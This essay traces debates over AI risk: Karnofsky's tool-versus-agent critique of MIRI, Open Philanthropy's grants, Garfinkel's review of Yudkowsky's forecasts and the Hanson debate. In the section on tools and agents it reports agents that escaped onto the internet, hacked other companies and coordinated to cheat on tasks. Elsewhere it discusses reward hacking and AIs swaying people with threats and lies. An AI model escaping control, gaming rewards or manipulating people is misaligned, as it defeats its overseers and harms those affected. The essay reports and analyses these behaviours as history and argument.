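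Yudkowsky challenged Karnofsky's 90% chance of disaster, asking how he could know that 100 brilliant people would all miss something. He argued that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, and that a proof was meant to make success possible, not to guarantee safety. The challenge was fair, since Karnofsky's number rested on intuition. But Yudkowsky had no experiment to offer either, and his confidence did not last. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

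Karnofsky's main point was the comparison between a tool and an agent with the same abilities. Yudkowsky's reply shows that a powerful tool could be dangerous, but not that it would be as dangerous as such an agent. A person who reads a plan before carrying it out will catch some bad plans, even if not all. Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought about how much safety human approval adds but had made little progress on stating it precisely. He left the other objections, and all the charges against the organisation, to his colleagues.

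The institute's later leaders accepted those charges. Soares became director of MIRI in June 2015. In an online question session that month, *I am Nate Soares, AMA!*, Soares (2015) said that the old institute "definitely made some obvious mistakes" and pointed readers to Karnofsky's critique. The lessons he listed included relying less on one's own theories and more on advice from people who had succeeded at something similar. His measures of success included papers in prestigious conferences and technical results by people outside MIRI. Karnofsky had found measures of this kind missing in 2012. MIRI still had only three researchers, however, when Soares listed them.

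### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In September 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of funding work on AI risk. He was by then running the Open Philanthropy Project, the grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell Labs.

He gave his reasons at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that every important subject has experts, and that if AI experts did not endorse the institute's arguments, they probably had strong objections they had not bothered to publish. His best guess was that they had in mind the difference between tools and agents. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI, he found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily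 have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

The decisive evidence was the reception of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case as MIRI but more carefully. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead it drew wide praise, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that giving AI the right values was a problem. None of the critics Karnofsky read used the argument about tools. Reports from an AI safety conference in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden objections did not exist.

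Karnofsky's mistake is common among people who judge an argument by who accepts it. Suppose a donor thinks an argument has a 50% chance of being flawed, and that experts would stay silent 90% of the time if it was flawed but only 30% of the time if it was sound. Their silence should raise the donor's estimate to 75%. If they would stay silent 80% of the time even about a sound argument, because nobody pays them to think about it, the estimate should rise only to 53%. Karnofsky concluded that AI risk had no established field of experts.

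Technical progress also weakened Karnofsky's case for tools. AI researchers were increasingly excited about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and this method might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. He had expected programmers to be able to see a tool's reasoning, but the newer programs were hard to inspect. He still thought the tool approach might work, but he was less confident than before.

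Karnofsky did not withdraw his criticisms of the old institute, but he wrote that MIRI had improved since 2012 and had dealt with some of them. He still valued feedback loops but no longer thought they were essential, partly because he had found more successes without them in the history of philanthropy than he expected. He also disclosed that he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had come to Open Philanthropy from Bostrom's institute at Oxford. He thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part in his change of mind. He is not the best judge of that, but anyone could check how *Superintelligence* was received.

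### Grants from a sceptical funder

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, which MIRI (2016) called its largest grant to date. Explaining the decision, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had "strong reservations about MIRI's research". MIRI had submitted five recent papers and results for review. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, read the papers, as did seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research and why it might matter.

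The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one thought that few computer scientists could have written the paper they reviewed. Together, the five pieces seemed comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers agreed that this line of research was especially unlikely to help if people developed transformative AI within twenty years using deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

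MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have enough time to discuss the work with its staff. If so, the poor reviews are weak evidence against the research, but outsiders also had no practical way to tell good work from bad, which was Karnofsky's complaint about feedback loops in 2012.

Open Philanthropy gave some money anyway because it was unsure of its own assessment and because MIRI had been writing about the problem of AI's values since 2001, when few others were. It also wanted to pay for the time that MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review. But it believed MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. A sympathetic funder had now reached much the same view that critics on LessWrong had expressed in 2010 with little evidence beyond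 their own acquaintances.

Several of the people who judged MIRI had old ties to it. Beckstead, who led the investigation, and Christiano had both helped Muehlhauser outline a paper in 2012, and Dewey had been a research associate of the institute. These ties make the harsh review more believable, since friends had little reason to exaggerate MIRI's faults, but they also make the decision to fund it somewhat less persuasive as an independent endorsement.

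A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) announced a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was that one outstanding machine learning researcher had very positively reviewed MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Most of the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now thought the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. This reasoning resembles the plea that Karnofsky had rejected in 2012, though a nontrivial chance is larger than an infinitesimal one, and he now had a specific expert's judgment to support it.

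Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) added $2,652,500, and a grant of $7,703,750 followed in 2020. A committee set the 2019 amount by combining its members' judgments. Together the four grants came to about $14.6 million, or 27 times the institute's 2009 budget. The institute had clearly improved, which was one of the outcomes Karnofsky had said he would welcome. He had also become a major source of its money, mainly because he had changed his mind about the cause rather than because he was persuaded by its research.

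### Tools and agents in 2026

For about a decade, neither side could claim to have won the argument about tools. The chatbots of 2023 were far more general than any earlier software, but they mostly just answered questions, much as Karnofsky had pictured. Then developers began to run the same kind of model as agents. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post on the first anniversary of the book, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) wrote that in 2025 agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex became able to automate software tasks lasting hours. They also wrote that agents inside OpenAI escaped onto the internet in May 2026 and began hacking other companies in July.

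The commercial pressure to build agents was easy to foresee, and Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh might still build an agent. A programmer who uses a model as a tool reads each command it suggests, runs it and reports the result. If a job takes 200 commands and each takes thirty seconds to check, the programmer spends 100 minutes checking. An agent runs the commands itself, reads the error messages and tries again while the programmer does something else. Karnofsky was wrong to expect tools to remain the normal way of using powerful AI.

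Karnofsky was right that calculation and action can be separate. Developers turn a chatbot into an agent largely by connecting it to software that carries out its commands and returns the results, and they can disconnect it again. But the separation is less clean than in Google Maps, because developers also train models to complete long tasks, and that training changes the model itself. Karnofsky had also hoped to read off a tool's reasons, but no one can simply do that with a neural network.

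Yudkowsky's picture of AI design does not fit today's systems well either. He expected builders to specify an AI's goals mathematically, and the institute wanted specialists who could find flaws in those formulas. Developers instead train a network to predict large amounts of text, then reward it for good answers and completed tasks. No programmer writes a utility function that covers everything the model should care about. Yudkowsky's warning about scoring fits these systems better than his picture of their design does, because a model that learns from rewards can learn to earn them in ways its developers did not want. He and his co-authors described the escaped agents of 2026 as coordinating to cheat on tasks.

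Karnofsky's prediction that the institute's theory would probably end up irrelevant has held up fairly well, since the leading models draw little on it and were developed using the approach that Open Philanthropy's advisers had thought least favourable to it. His claim that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove unimportant has not held up, because AI companies now employ teams to work on their models' goals. If we treat that claim as a 90% forecast that proved false, its Brier score is 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. His warning about a carefully proved Friendly AI remains untested, because nobody has built one.

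The cause, at least, has also gained endorsements, which Karnofsky had found lacking. Yudkowsky and colleagues reported praise for the book from the actor Whoopi Goldberg, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Only Bengio's praise is the kind of expert support that he had asked for.

Feedback was harder for the institute to supply. Soares argued in 2015 that theory could provide it, citing a colleague's proof that a proposed design for a safe agent was open to blackmail. Such a proof can show that a design fails on its own terms, but not whether anyone will build AI that way. In a later interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Karnofsky said that the field had changed from frustrating conceptual work to engineering in which researchers can tell whether they have solved a problem. They can tell because they now have powerful models to experiment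 on. The institute had no such models in 2012, which is a good excuse for its lack of experiments.

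## Yudkowsky's forecasting record and how far to defer to him

Karnofsky had once treated the silence of AI experts as evidence against the institute. By 2022 many people were instead tempted to expect an AI disaster because Yudkowsky did. On 1 April that year he wrote on LessWrong that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and that people could at best hope to "die with dignity", by which he meant that they should keep trying to improve their odds. He was serious, though some readers took the post for an April Fool's joke.

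Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, thought the post had alarmed people largely because Yudkowsky wrote it. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) argues that readers should defer to Yudkowsky's estimate no more than to that of any other clever person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel published it on 19 June 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. He still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at a few per cent, which he called extremely high.

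### Six examples, 1999 to 2022

Garfinkel's oldest example is about strong nanotechnology, meaning machines that can build objects atom by atom. In an essay last updated in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought deliberate misuse was virtually certain and wanted superhuman AI to come first. Garfinkel understood this to be a large part of why the Singularity Institute was founded, the reasoning being that only a superhuman AI could keep nanotechnology under control. Neither technology had arrived by 2010.

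The second example is the institute's own plans. In 2001 it guessed that its final-stage AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". It was also designing a programming language, Flare, which its promoters expected to solve problems that no other language realistically could. By 2005 Yudkowsky thought his latest theory might allow a very small team of brilliant people to build a general AI. Garfinkel knew of no promising later work based on any of this, though he admitted he had only skimmed some of the technical papers and had not properly read others.

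Garfinkel regarded those two as fairly clear misses and the next three as open to dispute. One is Yudkowsky's side of a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would take off. Another is Yudkowsky's confidence in the early 2010s, when he recalls putting the chance of disaster at around 50%. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's arguments had too many gaps to support that figure, and that his public writing made them sound even more conclusive. The arguments usually assumed an extremely sudden jump in AI's abilities, which many researchers later found less convincing.

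The remaining disputed example involves coherence arguments. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Starting with tea, this person will pay a penny to swap it for juice, another to swap the juice for coffee and a third to get the tea back. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices avoid this and certain other inconsistencies acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky used an argument of this kind as a foundation for the case that AI is dangerous. One might infer that a highly intelligent AI will be consistent, will therefore maximise something, and will therefore seize resources to do it.

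Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had objected to that chain of reasoning. A machine that only twitches also maximises a utility function that gives twitching the highest score, so the theorem alone does not imply that an AI will want resources. But in a comment on Garfinkel's post, Shah gave a better argument. People will build AIs to achieve things, so the AIs will probably have goals, and those goals may be bad. Yudkowsky's talk could have been a compressed version of that argument. Garfinkel accepted the point and said that he might drop the example.

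His last complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account and still seemed to think highly of his own forecasting. He concluded that the record was "at best fairly mixed" and that Yudkowsky tended to express dramatic views with too much confidence.

### Selection, youth and missing successes

Garfinkel called his own examples "cherry-picked" and said a fuller survey would give a better impression. His warning is honest, but it doesn't tell readers how far to discount the examples. A critic might present two failed predictions, each made with 90% confidence. The forecaster could be well calibrated, or so overconfident that such predictions come true only half the time. If both possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand and the forecaster made no other predictions, the two misses make overconfidence about 96% likely. If the forecaster also made eighteen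 predictions with 90% confidence that came true, overconfidence becomes less than 1% likely.

Garfinkel had no list of dated predictions like Kurzweil's to check, partly because Yudkowsky considered naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". In a long follow-up comment, Garfinkel explained that he had used the examples that came to mind first. He had read old papers and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and had come to think that a dramatic, overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. He conceded that his central claim about deference was "importantly under-supported" by the post, but he stood by the charge of overconfidence.

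Many readers thought it unfair to bring up views Yudkowsky held at twenty. He seems to have written much of the nanotechnology essay at seventeen, and on his website he tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person". One defender compared the essay to silly schoolwork, such as his own teenage belief that nuclear power stations were likely to explode. Garfinkel replied that few teenagers help to found an organisation because of such a belief and spend years working on it. Yudkowsky was also predicting then, as he did later, that an emerging technology would soon kill everyone. That similarity makes the old prediction more relevant than most things people write at twenty, but it is still weak evidence about a man of forty-two.

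A MIRI employee who defended Yudkowsky on most points agreed that the criticism of both early misses was fair. The employee was harshest about the second, calling it "very dumb" to expect the institute's first untested idea to produce a general AI. But the employee recalled that by the early 2010s Yudkowsky probably expected AI later than others who worried about it, and that he had expected humans to stay ahead of computers at the board game Go for longer than Carl Shulman did. If so, he has not always erred in the same direction.

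Garfinkel had also left out the 2001 forecast's caveats that the date was "only a guess" and depended heavily on funding. Another commenter defended a related estimate from 1999, in which Yudkowsky gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself past human level. Most people at the time would have put the chance of that happening in the 2020s near zero. By late 2026 this is a strong defence of his general sense of timing, but not of his belief that the institute would build the AI.

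Yudkowsky's supporters thought the largest omission was that he had taken AI risk seriously when almost nobody else did. The writer Gwern Branwen argued that most of the organisations whose researchers now disagreed with Yudkowsky would not exist without him. Garfinkel agreed that this counted in Yudkowsky's favour, but he didn't think it made Yudkowsky's probabilities reliable. He imagined someone who said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, most people's estimates rose but stayed much closer to 0% than to 50%. The person's early warning was useful, but their estimate was probably still too high.

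Some of the credit also belongs to others. A commenter found a mailing-list exchange from December 1998 in which Yudkowsky wanted to let a superhuman AI choose its own morality. Nick Bostrom replied that a highly intelligent AI need not be motivated to act morally, a point that later became one of Yudkowsky's main themes. Researchers also already knew that programs trained with rewards can earn them in unintended ways. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away from it, so it learned to ride in circles.

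Yudkowsky did not have time to check Garfinkel's post before it appeared, but he had already written about his early failed forecasts in an essay on AI timelines. In the essay's imaginary dialogue, he quotes his younger self, "a certain teenaged futurist" who predicted in 1999 that a war with nanotechnology would come before 2015. He admits that the prediction failed, but rejects any "Argument From Reckless Youth", in which someone who was once wrong concludes that nobody else can do better. He says that almost nobody attached probabilities to forecasts in 1999, and credits his younger self with being "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed".

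So Garfinkel was mistaken if he meant that Yudkowsky had never admitted these errors. He had better reason to ask what Yudkowsky had learned from them about predicting extinction, because the dialogue contains little about that. It also includes a joke that annoyed some readers, in which Yudkowsky asks how the forerunners of effective altruism could have known to use probabilities in 1999 when "I haven't told them to do that yet!" One reader pointed out that Hanson had been writing about betting on scientific questions since 1990.

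### The debate with Robin Hanson

The dispute with Hanson is the best test of Yudkowsky's judgment as an adult, because an informed opponent was making competing predictions at the same time. They argued in blog posts in late 2008 and in person in 2011. MIRI collected the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool that plans to use its tools to improve those tools until it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and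 it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should do any better.

Yudkowsky answered that the difference was what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A better computer mouse makes an engineer slightly faster without changing the engineer's brain, while an AI that rewrites its own code improves the system doing the rewriting. He thought this explained why human brains, but not Engelbart, had taken over the world.

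In the 2011 rematch he described the scenario he had in mind as "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team adds a few deep insights to what other researchers have published, builds an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, and sets off an intelligence explosion. Garfinkel drew four supporting reasons from the debate:

- A person's genetic information fits in less than a gigabyte.
- The brain's known principles look simple beside a computer operating system.
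- A small change in design seems to separate people from chimpanzees, which contribute nothing to science.
- Natural selection is a simple process, yet it produced the human mind.

None of these is strong evidence that an AI could take off with little computing power. Kurzweil also relied on the size of the genome, and Garfinkel's reply would apply to both him and Yudkowsky. A short program might be enough to produce a mind even if the computing power needed to run it remained the main obstacle. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, so extra computing power could explain much of the difference in ability.

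Garfinkel was less fair about the speed of the explosion. He wrote that Yudkowsky had found it plausible for economic output to rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. That number came from Hanson. Yudkowsky had said it "doesn't sound right" except for the final stage, after the AI had nanotechnology. He had also said that it might take some years to reach the critical point. Garfinkel gave the full quotation in a footnote and argued that even ten orders of magnitude, a ten-billion-fold increase, would be an extreme prediction. An economy growing at 3% a year would need about 780 years to grow that much.

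| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives progress? | A few deep insights, with little computing power | Many small insights, computing power and data | Favour Hanson |
| Who gets ahead? | Probably one small team, suddenly | Many developers, because ideas leak | Favour Hanson so far |
| What do the best systems look like? | One general design that learns many skills | Many separate modules and a large store of knowledge | Favour Yudkowsky |
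| When will advanced AI arrive? | Probably within decades | Much later | Favour Yudkowsky |
| How fast is the final stage? | Weeks or months | Faster and faster growth across the whole economy | Still open |

Hanson's worst call was his praise for Cyc, a project that tried to give a computer common sense through hand-written facts and rules. Modern AI developers abandoned that approach. Branwen thought deep learning looked much more like Yudkowsky's picture, because a few dozen lines of code can describe a general design that takes over one field after another. But that code produces little until developers run it with enormous amounts of data and computing power, so Hanson was right about the most expensive part. The need for so much computing power also matters for safety, because a project that requires a huge data centre is much harder to hide.

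Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's research, corrected a commenter who had cited him against Hanson. He had said that Hanson's dates for AI looked bad, but that the world looked more like Hanson's predictions on how gradual and widely spread progress would be. Even the MIRI employee, who thought Hanson had done worse overall, agreed that Yudkowsky had underestimated how much computing power AI would need and had probably overestimated the importance of an AI rewriting itself. The employee added that Yudkowsky deserved less credit than Dario Amodei and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, because he had not foreseen the success of deep learning.

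Neither man's forecast of the final stage has been fully tested. An intelligence explosion could still begin once AIs can do all the work of AI researchers, even after several years of gradual progress. But that gradual progress is evidence against the version in which the world hardly notices AI until a small team switches on the one that takes over.

### When a record is evidence and when it is an evasion

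Several commenters objected to discussing Yudkowsky's record at all. They said that he had set out his arguments at length and that critics should answer those. Garfinkel replied that he had answered them elsewhere, and that people rely on both arguments and records, though arguments matter more. Garfinkel also noted that Yudkowsky does not ask anyone to defer to him and has often warned against it.

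A forecaster's record matters most when readers can't check the reasoning themselves, just as an accountant's past mistakes matter more in a 400-page audit than in a column of ten figures that you can add up yourself. Readers can examine Yudkowsky's claim that a program may learn to earn rewards in unwanted ways, and answering it by citing what he said about nanotechnology in 1999 would be evasive. But no reader can retrace how he combined hundreds of such considerations into a probability near 100%. That number comes from his judgment, so it is fair to ask how accurate his judgment has been in the past.

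Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but thought Garfinkel had drawn the wrong lesson. Ngo argued that people who never say anything bold have no embarrassing record, so readers who defer only to the best-calibrated people will miss new ideas. He preferred to correct for the overconfidence and then give Yudkowsky's views considerable weight. He imagined a project that is worth funding only if Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims. Yudkowsky might put the chance at 90% and a typical researcher at 10%. Halving Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and giving it 30% of the weight, with the other 70% on the researcher's figure, yields 20.5%, about twice the researcher's estimate. That is a small difference by the standards of such uncertain projects.

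Shah thought the exact probability could matter far more. Suppose a donor who wants to prevent human extinction is choosing between work on AI and work on pandemics. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone anyway, preventing a fatal pandemic saves the future in only one case out of 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it does so in one case out of two, so the pandemic work is 5,000 times more valuable. Even at 95%, that work would be only a tenth as valuable as at 50%. Ngo is right about readers deciding which ideas to study, but Shah's point holds for a donor who has to divide a budget. Garfinkel wrote mainly for newcomers, many of whom were about to choose careers, and their position is closer to the donor's.

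Being right does not prove that someone's confidence was justified. Yudkowsky had written that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, was an obvious fact. Aaronson liked his explanations of the physics but thought he was too sure. A physicist in the discussion argued that if the interpretation is true, the people who were most sure of it deserve the most credit. Another reader answered that someone who is 99.9999999% sure that a tossed coin will land heads is a bad reasoner even if it does. That person would get an almost perfect Brier score for the toss, so one success at extreme confidence is weak evidence of good reasoning.

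Predictions of extinction are also hard to judge because nobody would be left to see them come true. One commenter suggested that surviving past 2010 was therefore no evidence against Yudkowsky's fears about nanotechnology. Another replied with a thought experiment in which you are in a room with your friend Eli, who is 99% sure that a device in the corner is a bomb with an even chance of exploding each minute. If you began by sharing his confidence, then after ten quiet minutes you should think there is only about a 9% chance that he is right. The first commenter conceded the point but remained uneasy, because Eli could never have won a bet on the bomb. Someone who predicts the end of the world can lose credibility from the prediction but never gain it, which is a good reason to look for earlier, smaller predictions that follow from the same theory.

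### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In their 2025 book for a general audience, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The claim is conditional and has no date, so it could go untested for decades if governments stop the technology, as the authors want. They defend their near-certainty by arguing that the result of superhuman AI is easy to predict even though its date is not. They compare this to an ice cube dropped into a glass of hot water, which anyone can predict will melt even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go.

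The comparison clarifies their claim but doesn't support it. People are sure about the ice because they have watched ice melt many times, and nobody has ever observed a superhuman AI. Having two authors also adds little. A commenter on Garfinkel's post had suggested counting Soares as independent support, since he entered the field much later and reached similar conclusions. Another replied that someone who disagreed with Yudkowsky would have been unlikely to become director of MIRI. Soares may well have reached his views by careful thought, but outsiders cannot give the two men's agreement the weight they would give agreement between strangers.

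*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, disappointed reviewers who shared some of their concerns. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, and Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, both complained that the argument had changed too little after a decade of advances in deep learning. The complaint is partly unfair, because the book discusses how developers make modern AI. It describes AI as grown rather than crafted, and much of its case depends on developers being unable to choose a trained network's goals. This is a real change from 2012, when Yudkowsky expected programmers to write utility functions. However, he is now more certain of the conclusion than when he put the danger at about 50%, even though the technology developed differently from how he had imagined it.

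Other critics focused on the book's comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, yet people invented contraception, and the book argues that AIs will likewise end up with strange goals of their own. The critics replied that evolution can change only genes, while training adjusts every connection in a network and so gives developers much finer control. A reader pointed out that developers usually make those adjustments using a fairly simple score, so being able to change every connection does not mean knowing which changes to make. This is a good answer to the claim of fine control, but it leaves open whether the resulting goals would be strange enough to lead AIs to kill everyone.

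The critics also wanted experiments and found almost none in the chapter on AI's goals. Defenders answered that some dangers may appear only in systems more capable than any that researchers can yet test, so people have to rely partly on reasoning. By the book's first anniversary, its authors could cite real events, including the escape of OpenAI's agents. The escape is evidence that AIs can pursue aims their developers did not intend, as the book had warned. It is much weaker evidence for the claim in the book's title, because the developers survived, investigated and could try to correct what had gone wrong. The authors' certainty depends on the claim that people will get no second chance with a superhuman AI.

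## Comparisons with religion, cults and ideologies

When a small group warns that the world may soon end and that hardly anyone else understands why, many outsiders think it sounds like a religion, whatever reasons the group gives. The comparison started as a joke about Kurzweil's admirers, and scholars later took it up seriously. Since 2025, critics have also been able to cite six violent deaths connected with a group that broke away from the rationalist community, the social circle around LessWrong.

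### "The rapture for nerds"

Many evangelical Christians expect a "rapture", in which Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven at the end of the world. The science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod called the Singularity "the rapture for nerds", and Horgan took up the phrase in a 2008 article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In a passage that The Dish reprinted in *The Singularity* (2008), he called the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He found the longing for transcendence understandable in a world of terrorism, poverty and climate change, but thought engineers should be working on those problems instead.

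Horgan's article was part of a special issue of IEEE Spectrum. In the issue's introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, the magazine complained that the debate was "too rarely a real argument" and that people were too fixated on avoiding death. For that reason, the editors had mostly invited writers who had not already taken a side.

Two years later, Horgan went further and called the movement a "cult" in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, a response to a long *New York Times* profile of Kurzweil. He described the Summit where he had debated Kurzweil as "a revival meeting for the faithful". He thought the profile implied that an idea with so many clever and successful believers must deserve attention. Horgan answered that he also knew clever Catholics and Buddhists, and their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible.

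Bill Gates's praise for Kurzweil's books is not enough reason to believe in the Singularity. Horgan's evidence against it came from medicine and brain science, and it doesn't depend on whether Kurzweil's admirers resemble a cult. Horgan answered Kurzweil's argument from the small size of the genome by pointing out that neuroscientists and geneticists kept finding deeper complexity. Ten years after the first draft of the human genome, doctors had seen few of the promised benefits, and one Alzheimer's treatment after another had failed. Horgan also wondered whether Kurzweil still believed his own predictions or was only selling books, courses and health supplements, but he had no evidence that Kurzweil was insincere, and Kurzweil had seemed "all too sincere" to him in person.

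Singularity Hub, a news site friendly to the movement, responded in 2010 by asking for better critics. The request was fair as a response to the name-calling, but the evidence from medicine was real criticism. A believer writing as Singularity Utopia was angrier. *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?* (Singularity Utopia, 2011) called the Singularity "the opposite of religion" because it rests on confidence in human science and skill instead of faith in supernatural powers. This is true of how the change is supposed to come about, but the story can still follow the same plot as a religious one.

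### Apocalyptic AI

In the journal article *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2008), a professor of religious studies at Manhattan College, listed three features of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. Believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies so that they can live there. In the Book of Revelation, for example, God will soon defeat the evil powers that make good people suffer, and the faithful will enter his kingdom in glorified bodies.

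Geraci found the same features in popular science books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In these books, people suffer because their bodies are limited and die. The new world is a cosmos filled with supremely intelligent machines, and people enter it by copying their minds into machines. Geraci (2010) developed the comparison in a book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, for which he interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online world Second Life.

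The Singularity movement closely resembles apocalyptic religion, but it is hard to say how surprising that is. Many plans to end some kind of suffering describe a bad present, a better future and people changed so that they can live in it. The campaign against smallpox promised a world without the disease, changed people's bodies through vaccination, and had succeeded by 1980. A historian could find an apocalyptic story in the campaign's posters, but that would not show whether the vaccine worked.

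The movement also differs from religion. In a later introduction to the subject, Geraci and Robinson noted that the theologian Noreen Herzfeld thought the advocates of digital immortality were at odds with most of what Christians mean by transcendence. The comparison also fits Kurzweil much better than Yudkowsky. In the ancient texts God guarantees a happy ending, and Kurzweil draws a similar assurance from exponential curves. Yudkowsky expects a catastrophe with no guarantee that anyone will survive, in which people who believed the warning would die along with those who dismissed it.

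Geraci also doubted the forecast, but he argued for those doubts separately. In *Engineering Prophecies*, he wrote that if a machine can answer your emails, people may simply have come to expect less of one another. He added that prophetic books have a poor record of predicting apocalypses, and that going from email tools or robot navigation to godlike machines would be a greater leap than enthusiasts admit. That leap is smaller now that AI agents can do long software tasks on their own. The record of failed prophecies has not improved, but how much it should count against predictions about AI depends on whether they are comparable to those prophecies.

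### Cegłowski's two kinds of argument

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski tried to keep such questions separate. In October 2016 he gave a talk in Zagreb about Bostrom's book, and published the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) still recommended it almost ten years later.

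Cegłowski imagined people in funny robes coming to your door to say that a UFO will arrive in two years. You can take the inside view, question them about their reasons and perhaps end up convinced. Or you can take the outside view and notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison. They will have a brilliant argument for ignoring your suspicions, but that argument is part of the inside view. Cegłowski's outside view is broader than the one forecasters use, because it covers the believers' appearance and behaviour as well as how similar claims have turned out.

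He began with the inside view, arguing that Stephen Hawking was far cleverer than his cat but could not talk it into a carrier, so an AI on a server might be equally unable to talk people into things. The example is weak because an owner who can't lift a cat can ask someone who can. An AI could also try to influence people with offers of money, threats and lies, which cats don't understand.

Cegłowski's argument was stronger when he described how developers built AI. They got their best results by training fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data. He saw nothing in a finished network that an AI could keep adjusting to make itself smarter, except by retraining it on more data. This was a good objection to the idea that a machine could transform itself over a weekend, and it has held up better than Yudkowsky's expectation that a small team would need little computing power. It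 does not rule out a slower loop in which AIs help people design and train the next network.

Cegłowski also argued that engineers who can't even build a secure webcam could not write flawless ethics for a self-improving machine when they get only one chance. Yudkowsky and Soares give much the same warning in their 2025 book, but they draw a conclusion Cegłowski did not want, that nobody should build the machine. He also called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", because nobody could test it experimentally with the technology of the day. That was largely true in 2016, before researchers had powerful models to study.

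In the talk, he also described the movement's believers. He said they imagine building something all-powerful and all-knowing that will be either kind or a devil, and feel that they must act now and need money. In his view, this gives committed atheists the comforts of faith without their noticing, and he called it "Religion 2.0". He also distrusted the believers' arithmetic. By their reasoning, if ten million billion people might live in the future, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in a billion saves ten million lives on average, which outweighs helping a hungry child today. He recalled that people under communism were also told that they must fix the world first and that ordinary comforts would follow.

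The arithmetic is a fair target, but most people who worry about AI do not rely on it. They think a disaster is fairly likely, and Yudkowsky had rejected arguments from tiny probabilities. The result of taking the outside view depends on which claims we compare. Suppose that one in a thousand doomsday groups is right, and that you would find a right one convincing 90% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. If a group convinces you, you should still give it only about a 0.3% chance of being right. But if the claim belongs with scientists' warnings about new technologies, and one in five of those is right, the same rates would give it about a 43% chance. Cult-like signs such as funny robes are a reason to choose the first comparison, while the support of leading AI researchers, which was growing by 2016, is a reason to choose the second.

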